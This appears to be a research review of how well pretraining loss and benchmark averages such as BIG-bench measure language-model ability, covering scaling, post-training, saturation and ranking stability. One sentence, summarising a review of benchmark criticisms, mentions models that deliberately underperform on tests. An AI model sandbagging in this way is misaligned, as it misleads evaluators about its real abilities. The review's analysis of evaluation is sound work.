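HellaSwag is an example of a predictable task. CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, was nonmonotonic, with scores that first improved and then got worse as loss fell. MMLU scores improved overall in both sets of models that Lourie and colleagues compared, but they were much noisier in one set than in the other. On breakthrough tasks, scores stay near chance and then improve quickly, and Du and colleagues link such jumps to particular values of loss.

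Inverse scaling, in which better text predictors do worse on a task, is the most surprising of the six, and McKenzie and colleagues studied it in *Inverse Scaling* (2023). It can happen when a task rewards an unlikely continuation. Suppose the instructions are to write out a famous proverb but change its last word. A weak model may not have learned the proverb, so it doesn't strongly favor the usual ending, while a stronger model has learned it and may give that ending a high probability despite the instruction. On some tasks, performance falls and then recovers as models grow.

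The 39% figure depends on the models and test conditions, so it isn't the share of tasks that are predictable in general. All the models were small by current standards, and many of the tasks were hard for them. Gadre and colleagues had chosen their 17 tasks partly to avoid this problem, requiring that a model with 154 million parameters beat chance by at least 10 points on each.

Lourie and colleagues showed how much the conditions matter by comparing these results with another group's on ten shared tasks. Performance on CommonsenseQA was nonmonotonic in the first set but followed a clean curve in the second, where the questions had more answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, showed a trend in the first set but looked trendless in the second, because those models covered too narrow a range of losses. They excluded one of the ten tasks, a test of social reasoning called SIQA, because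 one version of the testing software had the wrong answers marked as correct. Some irregular curves may therefore come from the test rather than the models.

### Equal loss with different ability

Two models can also have the same training data and the same loss but different abilities. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced such models for *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. They generated artificial text from known rules, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss exactly, and trained models to fill in missing words until their loss was very close to that minimum. They found that training for longer after the loss had levelled off, using a larger model, or changing the training method could change task performance with almost no change in loss.

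For the last of these, Liu and colleagues trained one model normally and another with an extra objective meant to make it less useful for other tasks. The losses were nearly equal, at 3.204 and 3.206, but the normal model scored 89.9% at identifying hidden grammatical categories and the other scored 83.1%. They attribute such differences to flatness, meaning how little the loss rises when the parameters change slightly. Flatter models did better, and they proved that, under certain assumptions, a standard training method drifts towards flatter solutions once it has reached the minimum loss.

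However, Liu and colleagues measured task performance by training a classifier on the models' internal representations or by fine-tuning the whole model. Two models at the minimum loss would respond in the same way to text like their training data, because they assign it the same probabilities. The experiments show that models with equal loss can perform differently after further training. Similarly, *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that the setting with the lowest pretraining loss did not always give the best model after fine-tuning.

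*Nexus* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct counterexample, using real training data and base models. Training data come from many sources, such as web pages, code and mathematics, and ordinary training minimises the average loss over all of them. The resulting parameters can be a good compromise but far from the best for any one source. The Nexus method steers training towards parameters that are close to the best for every source. It takes small steps on several batches of text, each starting where the last one ended, then updates the model using the total movement. This favours changes that help on several batches.

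A simplified calculation shows why this could help without lowering the training loss. Suppose the loss on each source is a bowl-shaped function of the parameters, all the bowls are equally steep, and a new task is drawn from the same distribution as the sources. Chen and colleagues proved that in this case

expected loss on the new task = training loss + aσ²/K

where a is the steepness of the bowls, K is the number of sources and σ² measures how far apart the bottoms of the bowls are. Two models can have the same training loss but different values of σ², and the one with the smaller value will do better on new tasks.

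In the largest experiment, Chen and colleagues trained two models with 3 billion parameters that differed only in the use of Nexus. Nexus lowered the loss from 1.606 to 1.602. It raised accuracy on GSM8K from 44% to 59% and the average over eight benchmarks from 37.1% to 40.3%, although the score on one benchmark fell. An optimiser called Muon lowered the loss by 0.029, about seven times as much, but raised the average by only 2.3 points.

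Unstable scores could explain part of the gain on GSM8K, but probably not the whole result, because loss on the correct answers fell on all eight benchmarks. Loss on a private collection of text also fell, by 0.012, which is three times the change in pretraining loss. Measuring loss on different held-out text would therefore have revealed some of the improvement.

A model's shape may also matter. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compared a wide model with 64 layers and a narrow one with 256 layers, both trained on the same 250 billion tokens. The wide model had a clearly lower training loss but did slightly worse on tasks. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had found that neither shape nor optimiser settings made much difference, but they tested only common choices and said that new training methods might behave differently, as Nexus seems to.

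### Equal ability is not the same as predictable ability

Separating two claims makes the evidence for and against loss easier to reconcile. The first is that models with equal loss have equal ability, so a model's score s is a function f of its loss L alone, s = f(L). The second is that people can extrapolate f to losses that no model has yet reached.

The first claim can be true when the second is false. In the breakthrough row of the table of invented scores, every model with a loss of 2.7 might score 50%, whatever its size or design, but someone who had seen only the first three models would have no reason to expect that score. The first claim can also be true when models with lower loss score worse. On the nonmonotonic task, all models with a loss of 2.4 might score 33%, which is lower than the score of models with a loss of 3.0.

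In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie and colleagues accept the first claim for models with the same training data and call it the perplexity–capability correspondence. This is consistent with the 2025 paper, which Lourie also led, because its irregular curves are mainly evidence against extrapolation. The newer paper takes the correspondence largely from Mayilvahanan and colleagues, but also tests it on two versions of the Transformer that differ in where they rescale the numbers passing through the network. Both versions followed the same trend of accuracy against loss on several easy benchmarks.

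The correspondence is useful even to a researcher who doesn't know which loss a particular ability requires. If a new design needs less compute to reach each loss, it also needs less compute to reach each ability that depends on loss. This reasoning works for comparing architectures or optimiser settings, but not for choosing training data, because changing the data changes f.

Equal loss therefore implies equal ability only under fairly strict conditions. The models need the same training data, or at least versions of the same documents, and their losses must be measured on the same held-out text. They should be base models trained by ordinary methods, since Nexus shows that an unusual method can break the link between loss and ability. The claim is also more likely to hold for averages, or for the probability of correct answers, than for accuracy on one small test at one checkpoint.

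Extrapolating to a larger model's score also requires a task whose scores follow a regular curve as loss falls. The models already tested must cover a wide enough range of losses to show the curve's shape, and some must do better than chance, or the curve will not show where improvement begins. Researchers must also predict the larger model's loss before they can convert it into a score. Lourie and colleagues found that these loss predictions become unreliable far beyond the data. When they fitted the same scaling law to separate samples of small models, their estimates of the lowest possible loss varied widely.

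## Does loss still track ability after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning?

Pretraining loss describes a base model, but most people use models that have had post-training. Pretraining rewards a model for matching the probabilities of ordinary text, while post-training rewards it for useful answers. These goals can conflict. Suppose questions on web pages are followed half the time by an answer and half the time by another question, as in an exam paper. A base model that gives each continuation a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 1 bit at that point, which is the minimum. Fine-tuning might raise the probability of an answer to 0.98. Users would then almost always get an answer, but the average loss at that point on web pages would rise to 2.8 bits.

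Real models show the same effect. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that small models' perplexity on web text rose after fine-tuning on mathematics, code and question answering. Some of that rise may come from a harmless shift in the kind of text the models tend to produce, and some may come from lost knowledge, but the total rise doesn't show how much comes from each.

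Loss on the fine-tuning examples can be misleading too. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) trained models to answer questions as agents, which work through a task in several steps. Loss on held-out examples was lowest after about one pass through the data and then rose, while accuracy kept improving for several more passes. Choosing the version with the lowest loss would have reduced accuracy by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points. One likely reason is that loss rises when a model confidently takes a different route from the example, even if that route also works.

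### Gains that pretraining loss cannot register

The research organisation Epoch AI compared two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and o1-high. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions with four options each, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1-high scored 77%, or 31% and 69% after correcting for chance. On the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, they scored 50% and 95%. Epoch AI estimates that o1's extra training used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and that using the same amount for more pretraining would have made almost no difference.

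If o1 was built on GPT-4o, both models have the same pretraining loss. OpenAI has not confirmed that it was, and Epoch AI calls both the shared base and the compute figure its best guesses. The comparison also does not separate the effect of o1's extra training from the effect of spending longer on each answer.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a cleaner case because its base model is known. Over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 10% to 71%. Epoch AI puts the compute for this at a fifth of the base model's pretraining compute, while *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) puts it at 3.75%. On either estimate, a small addition to training produced a large gain, which the base model's loss does not reflect because it was fixed before reinforcement learning began.

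Reasoning at answer time adds ability without any training. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so writing out intermediate steps lets it do more work before it gives an answer. Predicting "1776" straight after "37 × 48 =" is harder than writing that 37 × 50 is 1850, that 37 × 2 is 74, and that the difference is 1776. Loss on a text that contains only the problem and its answer measures how well the model predicts the answer without those steps.

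Developers can lengthen this reasoning without changing the model's weights (its parameters). *CoScale-RL* (2026) describes a method by Muennighoff and colleagues that adds the word "Wait" to make a model keep thinking. Developers can also sample many answers and take the most common one. If a model is right 60% of the time on a yes/no question and its attempts are independent, the majority of 15 attempts is right 79% of the time. Tools also help, and Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's o3 did much better with them than without. None of these methods changes the model's loss on held-out text.

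### When the base model with lower loss ends up worse

Several experiments have found cases where a base model's pretraining loss doesn't predict how good the model will be after post-training.

One involves weight decay, a setting that shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* compared models that differed only in this setting, then fine-tuned them on six reasoning tasks in fields such as mathematics and medicine. The table shows which of the tested weight decay values did best by each criterion.

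| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Weight decay with lowest pretraining loss | Weight decay with best results after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In the last group, raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 increased the pretraining loss from 2.609 to 2.706, but the model with the higher loss was noticeably better after fine-tuning. Overall, lower loss still tended to go with better results, and in the largest model the same weight decay gave both the lowest loss and the best results after fine-tuning. Each group had at most ten models, so these trends are only suggestive.

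Longer pretraining can also make the fine-tuned model worse even as it lowers the loss. Springer and colleagues took checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, and fine-tuned each on the same conversations. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, though, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint did up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and 2% worse on the ARC science questions than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint. Overall, it was about as good as the checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens, halfway through pretraining.

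These checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate (the size of the training steps), which could have affected the comparison. Springer and colleagues therefore trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch, finishing every run at a learning rate of zero, and again found that fine-tuning did more damage after longer pretraining. Random noise of a fixed size also raised perplexity more in models that had trained for longer, and eventually the extra damage outweighed the improvement in the base model.

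They explain this with a simplified linear model that learns the strongest patterns in its data first. Each new pattern lowers the loss but also makes the model more sensitive to noise. If the model has d dimensions and the noise has size γ, learning a pattern of strength σ makes the disturbed model worse whenever σ is below 2dγ². Late in training only weak patterns are left, so further learning eventually makes the disturbed model worse.

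OLMo-1B had been trained on about 3,000 tokens per parameter, 150 times the Chinchilla ratio. OLMo-7B showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens, or roughly 430 per parameter. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) found that chat models made from late pretraining checkpoints were about as good as those made from the final checkpoint. Harm from extremely long training is well supported for small models, but nobody has shown where it would begin in a much larger one.

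The noise experiments suggest measuring how well a model withstands changes to its parameters. Liu and colleagues linked this property, called flatness, to task performance. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* tested training methods that favour flatness. In models with 20 to 150 million parameters, these methods improved results after post-training and reduced forgetting by up to 80%. A short extra phase of this kind of training on OLMo-2-1B cut forgetting by 31% when the model was later fine-tuned on mathematics.

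Parameter changes that improve a model may be easier to find near a good base model. *Neural Thickets* (2026) tested 1,000 random parameter changes to each of several Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on reasoning tasks. The changes were improvements more often in the larger and better models. Greater scale therefore seems to make post-training easier, even though very long training of a small model can make it harder.

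Sometimes neither loss nor early test scores show that models will respond differently to further training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly trained model and gave each a different final 500 million tokens of pretraining, at most 1% of what came before. After identical fine-tuning, the six scored within about one point of each other on following instructions, refusing requests and general capability. Identical further training then produced very different results, whether it used examples of preferred answers or reinforcement learning.

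*Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (Zeng, Hui and colleagues, 2025) made 50 variants of a one-billion-parameter model and compared all 1,225 pairs. The variant with lower perplexity did better after fine-tuning in only 33% to 38% of pairs, depending on the task, which is worse than chance. This is the most dramatic failure of loss, but it is less relevant than it looks.

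But the variants had seven different training objectives. Some were trained to fill gaps in a text as well as, or instead of, predicting the next token, and such a model can have a high next-token loss simply because it was trained on something else. When Zeng and colleagues measured perplexity on gap-filling instead, the success rate rose to between 61% and 70%. A test of answering questions from supplied documents, with a few worked examples in the prompt, had a success rate of 70% to 77%. The result is a reason not to compare losses across training objectives, but it is less relevant to developers choosing between models that were all trained on next-token prediction.

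### What reinforcement learning curves measure

Reinforcement learning has scaling curves of its own, which plot success at tasks instead of loss. Khatri and colleagues set aside 1,000 mathematics problems from their training set. Every 100 training steps, the model tried each problem 16 times, and the pass rate was the share of attempts that succeeded. They fitted the formula

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

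where C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which half the possible gain has arrived, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose R₀ is 30%, A is 60% and B is 1. The pass rate is then 45% at C_mid, 52.5% at three times that compute and 57% at nine times.

For a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the pass rate over the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the pass rate up to 100,000. Scores on AIME problems also rose steadily, so the gains weren't confined to problems like those in training.

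The ceiling A depends on the training method, the model and the problems, whereas no training method can change the floor E in the pretraining formula. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, the fitted ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. Each pass rate is also measured on a particular set of problems, so two developers' curves are no more comparable than losses on different texts.

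These curves have a shorter track record of prediction than pretraining laws. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that forecasts in mathematics were highly reliable up to twice the compute used for fitting, but forecasts in coding and planning varied more. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no scaling law holds for every kind of task environment. Many runs also stop before the curve flattens, so they give little information about where the ceiling is. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), for example, reports long, log-linear improvement, in which each doubling of compute adds about the same amount.

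### Is a lower loss still the better starting point?

Defenders of loss as a measure can accept all this and still argue that a base model with lower loss is usually the better one to post-train. The best evidence for this comes from chess. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the moves in human games, fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations, and then trained them on puzzles with reinforcement learning. A model earned a reward only if every move in its solution was correct.

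Models with lower pretraining loss tended to solve puzzles better after reinforcement learning. In this case, more reinforcement learning strengthened the relationship. The rank correlation rose in magnitude from 0.93 with little reinforcement learning to 0.99 with the most, where 1 would mean the two orders matched exactly. Models that had seen more pretraining data also improved faster. With a small total budget, starting reinforcement learning early from a weak base model was a poor use of compute. As the budget grew, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose, from 5% to 32% in the smallest model tested.

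This strongly supports a narrow claim. The chess models differed in size and training length but shared the same kind of data and the same method. Shen and colleagues didn't vary weight decay or the other choices that make loss a worse predictor of later performance. They found a similar pattern in mathematics, using checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter language model. Because those checkpoints came from a single run, anything else that improved steadily during training would have predicted the results as well as loss did.

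*Front-Loading Reasoning* found that fine-tuning could not make up for too little reasoning data in pretraining, which supports the view that the base model matters. But some high-quality pretraining data barely improved the base model and then produced a 4% gain after fine-tuning, so measurements on the base model would have undervalued that data.

Loss can become a useful predictor again when it is measured on better-chosen text. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) studied ten public base models from several developers, and their post-trained versions, to predict scores on SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes real software bugs. Base models can rarely operate the tools this requires, so Yu and colleagues recorded successful runs by stronger models and reran the software's tests after every change to the code. They then measured each base model's loss, in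 bits per byte, on the step that first made the tests pass.

This loss ranked the ten models in almost the same order as SWE-bench Verified did after post-training, with a rank correlation of 0.964. Averaging the loss over all the steps gave a correlation of 0.915. For HumanEval, a standard test of writing short programs, the correlation was −0.394, so base models that scored higher on it tended to make slightly worse agents. Ten models is a small sample, but the result agrees with earlier evidence from long documents that loss is most informative on the tokens where the skill matters.

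Those ten models differed greatly in size and training, and choosing between close variants of one model is harder. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes an extra stage of training for Nvidia's Nemotron models. After identical fine-tuning, one model scored 64.5 on SWE-bench Verified with the extra stage and 60.7 without it. Measures taken on the base models did not reliably predict such gains, so the developers gave each candidate a short, standard round of fine-tuning and compared the results.

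## What does an average over many tasks, such as the BIG-bench score, measure?

A benchmark average measures a model's performance on a particular mixture of tasks. People choose the tasks, the scoring rules and the weights, and different reasonable choices can rank a different model first. The average still avoids the main weakness of pretraining loss, because researchers can run benchmarks on a finished model, with whatever post-training, reasoning time and tools it has.

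### The construction and scoring of BIG-bench

Srivastava and colleagues released BIG-bench in 2022 as a community project. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), 450 authors from 132 institutions contributed its 204 tasks. A team of human experts attempted the tasks to check that the problems were sound and to provide a human score for comparison. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023) lists linguistics, physics, biology, child development, social bias and software development among the tasks' subjects.

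BIG-bench tasks are uneven in quality. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) searched the collection for usable tasks. Of 127 tasks with a standard format and a single part, 53 had fewer than 150 questions, and seven of the remaining 74 had no human score. Small tasks give noisy results. If a model is right half the time, its score on 150 questions has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Yet the overall average gives small tasks the same weight as large ones.

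Since the tasks use different scoring rules, BIG-bench converts each raw score to a common scale:

normalised score = 100 × (raw − low) / (high − low)

Each task's contributors set the two anchors. The low anchor is the raw score that counts as poor performance, usually the score expected from guessing. The high anchor is the raw score that counts as very good performance, roughly what a human expert would achieve. On a four-option test with anchors of 25 and 100, the rescaling is the same as the correction for chance described earlier, and a raw score of 40 becomes 20. With a high anchor of 85, it would become 25. Raw scores below the low anchor become negative, and those above the high anchor become more than 100.

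The anchors also work as hidden weights. An extra percentage point of raw accuracy adds one point to the normalised score when the anchors are 0 and 100, but two points when they are 50 and 100. The overall BIG-bench score is the mean of the normalised scores, so a score of 20 could come from a model that is slightly better than guessing at everything or from one that is excellent at a fifth of the tasks and guesses on the rest. (Srivastava and colleagues also rated how steadily or abruptly scores on each task rose with model size, using measures that Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, describe.)

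### BIG-Bench Hard and BIG-Bench Extra Hard

BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) consists of 23 BIG-bench tasks on which no model had yet beaten the average human rater. It has 6,511 questions, with up to 250 per task. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) lists the other filters, which removed tasks with more than three parts, fewer than 103 examples, no human score, or answers that a program could not mark by exact match or multiple choice. This selection makes BBH unrepresentative of BIG-bench as a whole. Its average measures performance on tasks that models did badly on in 2022 and that are easy to mark.

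Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) report in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* that models now score above 90% on BBH, and that the benchmark has flaws. Eight of its 23 tasks have only two possible answers, so random guessing is right about half the time. One task asks which shape a set of drawing commands produces, and the answer is "triangle" whenever there are three line commands.

Kazemi and colleagues, most of them at Google, replaced each BBH task with a harder one to make BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), which has 4,520 questions. They kept revising each task until two Google models scored below 70% on it. For example, BBH asks for the truth value of expressions such as "(not True) or False". Longer expressions were still too easy, because the model solved them by writing a line of Python, so the researchers replaced some of the terms with sentences such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa". As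 they acknowledge, this method tailors the benchmark to the weaknesses of the two models they used.

BBEH also changed the average to a harmonic mean, which is the number of tasks divided by the sum of 1/(score + 1) over the tasks. Low scores dominate this sum, so a model needs to do reasonably well at every task to get a high average. The table compares the harmonic mean with a plain mean of the same task scores.

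| Model | Plain mean of 23 tasks | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 54.3 | 44.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 35.2 | 6.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.4 | 9.8 |
| GPT-4o | 22.8 | 6.0 |

DeepSeek R1 is far ahead of Gemini 2.0 Flash on the plain mean but behind it on the harmonic mean, mainly because it scored zero on two tasks. If it had scored 10 on each of those, its harmonic mean would have more than doubled, to 14.9, while its plain mean would have risen by less than one point. The harmonic mean suits someone who needs a model without serious gaps, but a couple of very low scores can decide the result. Kazemi and colleagues found that scores below chance mostly came from models whose long outputs broke down before they gave a usable answer.

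Neither mean shows what a model is good at. OpenAI's o3-mini (high) scored 90 at counting objects in a long list, while GPT-4o scored 6.5. But GPT-4o was better at recognising sarcasm (38.5 to 24) and at picking the funniest caption for a cartoon (23 to 16). These scores date from February 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since.

### Saturation

BBH is one of many benchmarks that no longer separate the best models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems achievable. The study examined 60 benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated. It left out BIG-bench because BIG-bench had no up-to-date leaderboard. Older benchmarks were more often saturated. Keeping the test questions private made little difference, but benchmarks that experts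 put together took longer to saturate.

To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap, and call the result R. The saturation index is exp(−R²), which is 1 when the scores are equal. The standard error depends on the number of questions, but they replace that number with its square root so that huge benchmarks don't dominate. If the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90% on a test with 2,500 questions, the index is 0.88 (high saturation) with the square root, but 0.002 (very low) with the full number. When they switched to the full number, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same class, although the order of the benchmarks hardly changed. The finding that older benchmarks are more saturated is therefore more reliable than the estimate that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated.

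Saturation also changes what an average measures. If two models both score about 95% on 15 of 23 tasks, the other eight tasks determine which has the higher average. So the same benchmark can compare strong models on a much narrower mix of skills than it does weak models.

### How weights can reverse a ranking

Here are two invented models on three tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Equal weights | Task 3 counted twice |
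|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 50 | 40 | 60 | 55 |
| Model B | 60 | 65 | 50 | 58.3 | 56.25 |

Model A is 30 points ahead on the first task, 15 behind on the second and 10 behind on the third. If the third task has weight w and the others have weight 1, A has the higher weighted average when 30 − 15 − 10w is positive, which means when w is below 1.5. The results don't show what w should be.

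This can happen without anyone deliberately changing the weights. Adding a fourth task that closely resembles the third has the same effect as counting the third twice. In an open project like BIG-bench, a skill's weight depends partly on how many people happened to contribute tasks that need it.

### Tasks as voters

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare this problem to an election in which the models are candidates and the tasks are voters. Some benchmarks use only each task's ranking of the models. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, a central result in voting theory, applies to these directly. With at least three models and three tasks, no method of combining rankings can handle every possible set of rankings and also meet three conditions:

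- No single task decides the overall ranking alone.
- If every task ranks one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two.

Benchmarks that count wins break the third condition. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks. On four tasks the models rank L1, L2, L3 from best to worst, on three they rank L2, L3, L1, and on two they rank L3, L1, L2. If a model earns a win each time it beats another model on a task, L1 and L2 have ten wins each and L3 has seven. Adding a model L4 that is worse than L2 on every task but beats L1 on three gives L2 nine more wins and L1 only six. L2 then leads by 19 to 16, even though L1 still beats L2 on six of the nine tasks.

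BIG-bench averages scores instead of rankings, so Arrow's theorem doesn't cover it. To see how stable such averages are, Zhang and Hardt replaced part of a task's answer key with random answers. This pulls every model's score towards chance. The models stay in the same order on that task, but the gaps between their scores shrink, as if the task had less weight. Zhang and Hardt used an algorithm to search for the mixture of such changes that disturbed the overall ranking most. They also measured diversity, which is 0 if all tasks rank the models identically and 1 if the rankings are unrelated.

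| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs of models that swapped places | Largest move by one model, as a share of the possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |

Across the benchmarks studied, which included BBH, the correlation between diversity and the share of swapped pairs was 0.96. If all tasks rank the models alike, changing the tasks' weights can't change the overall ranking. The more the tasks disagree, the more the ranking can depend on the weights.

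These figures describe a worst case, because the algorithm could make one task count about a hundred times as much as another. But on the Open LLM Leaderboard, 13% of pairs of models still swapped order when every task kept at least half its original answers, a change about as large as the one that reversed the two invented models.

Model rankings on real tasks may also differ in a regular pattern, which would make Arrow's result less worrying. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) points to "single-peaked" rankings in MMLU results. Rankings are single-peaked if the models can be arranged in one order, the same for every task, so that on each task one model ranks highest and the models on either side of it rank lower the further away they are. With such rankings, majority comparisons between pairs of models never form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

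### Do benchmarks measure what their names suggest?

Averaging over many tests doesn't correct for tests that measure the wrong thing. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 78.2% defined the ability they were meant to test, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. At least 27% included questions chosen because they were easy to obtain. About a fifth required answers in a particular format, so a model could fail by giving a correct answer in the wrong format.

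*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato et al., 2025) reviews about 100 studies from several disciplines for the European Commission's research centre. It groups their criticisms of benchmarks into nine kinds, including poor documentation, commercial incentives to chase high scores, and models that deliberately underperform. The review includes only papers whose main subject was the shortcomings of benchmarks, so it doesn't show how common these problems are.

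*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" were separate abilities and the benchmarks measured them well, two reasoning benchmarks should agree with each other more than with a knowledge benchmark. Often, though, benchmarks with different capability labels agreed about as well as benchmarks with the same label. In some cases, a shared format, such as multiple choice, predicted agreement better than a shared label. BBQ accuracy, a measure of social bias, agreed more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

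Desai and colleagues used models ranging from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and large models tend to beat small ones at almost everything. Abilities that look inseparable across such a wide range could still vary separately among models of similar strength. But the result means that a benchmark with a new label doesn't necessarily add a new ability to an average.

A model's ranking on a leaderboard is also related to who submitted it. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages six benchmarks. Information about the contributor explained about 9% of the variation relevant to the rankings, more than the model's architecture did. Contributors also train their models differently, so not all of this variation is measurement error.

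Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, trace many of these problems to the lack of an explicit theory of capability. A plain average assumes that every question is equally informative and that mistakes are random. AI mistakes often aren't random, since rewording a question can change the answer. Psychologists have other theories. In item response theory, the probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(aθ − b)))

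where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Two models with the same number of correct answers can then have different estimated abilities, because questions with a high a count for more. Another theory treats ability as a list of skills. Answering "3 + 4 − 1" requires both addition and subtraction, so a model that has mastered only one of them will usually fail.

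Jo and Wilson ask evaluators to state which theory they are using and why, but don't claim that one theory is right for every test. An evaluator who averages over tasks as varied as BIG-bench's would have to explain what single ability, if any, detecting sarcasm and counting objects have in common.

### Wrong answer keys and leaked questions

If 5% of the answers in a test's key are wrong, a model that is always right will score 95%, and a model can score higher only by reproducing some of the key's mistakes. These errors matter most near the top scores, where small differences decide which model ranks first.

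This happened with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that was the main image-recognition benchmark of the 2010s. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compared the original labels with new ones based on human judgements. Accuracy on the original labels closely tracked accuracy on the new ones among weaker models, but less closely among the best models. Several of the best models matched the new labels more often than the original labels did. One model scored 89.0% on the original labels and 91.2% on the new ones.

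Some questions have no single right answer. In one BIG-bench question, Robin misses a flight and Cameron picks Robin up from the airport. The question asks what will happen to Robin and offers "Be in a car", "Pick up their friend" and "Be on a plane". *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) describes a study in which people rated each option from 1 to 100 on questions like this. Such ratings can show that people are divided or unsure, which an answer key with one correct option can't.

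A model that would otherwise score 60% will score 68% if it has memorised leaked answers to a fifth of the questions. Researchers usually check for leaks by testing models on new questions of the same kind. Bean and colleagues note that models did significantly worse on new questions resembling those in GSM8K, which probably means that the originals had leaked. They add that a popular benchmark can mislead even without a leak, because researchers keep the methods that happen to do well on it.

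A lower score on new questions doesn't prove a leak, however, because the new questions may be harder. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) collected a new test set by following the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14%, but the order of the models changed very little. On an easier version of the new test, where accuracy hardly fell, none of the top 13 models moved more than two places. If memorisation had caused most of the drop, models that had memorised more should have fallen in the ranking.

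### When rankings agree

The best defence of benchmarks is that they can rank models correctly even when the scores themselves are unreliable. *ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) tested this with a dataset that matches ImageNet in size, with 1,000 categories of 1,000 images each, but is otherwise designed to be as different as possible. Its categories are arbitrary and differ from ImageNet's, and a program assigned the labels using captions from the web. Nine well-known model designs, trained from scratch on this dataset, ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet, and the relative improvements from one to the next were similar.

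This is good evidence that ImageNet identified better designs, and that researchers would have made much the same progress with a different dataset. It is weaker evidence for rankings of language models. The nine designs span years of progress and differ widely in accuracy, whereas leaderboards often compare models that are nearly tied. Salaudeen and Hardt also gave every design the same training data and tuning budget. Companies train their language models on different data, which may happen to include a lot of practice for a particular test.

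Practice on a type of question seems to affect how models rank. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compared models on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of mathematics problems, and found that the models ranked differently on each. The two rankings agreed much better after each model had a short round of training on the task. Part of the original disagreement therefore arose because some models were already more familiar with the type of question. Preparing all the models in the same way partly corrects for this.

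When all the tasks rank models alike, their average is stable but adds little, because any one task would have given nearly the same ranking. The average adds more information when the tasks disagree, but it then depends more on how the tasks are weighted.

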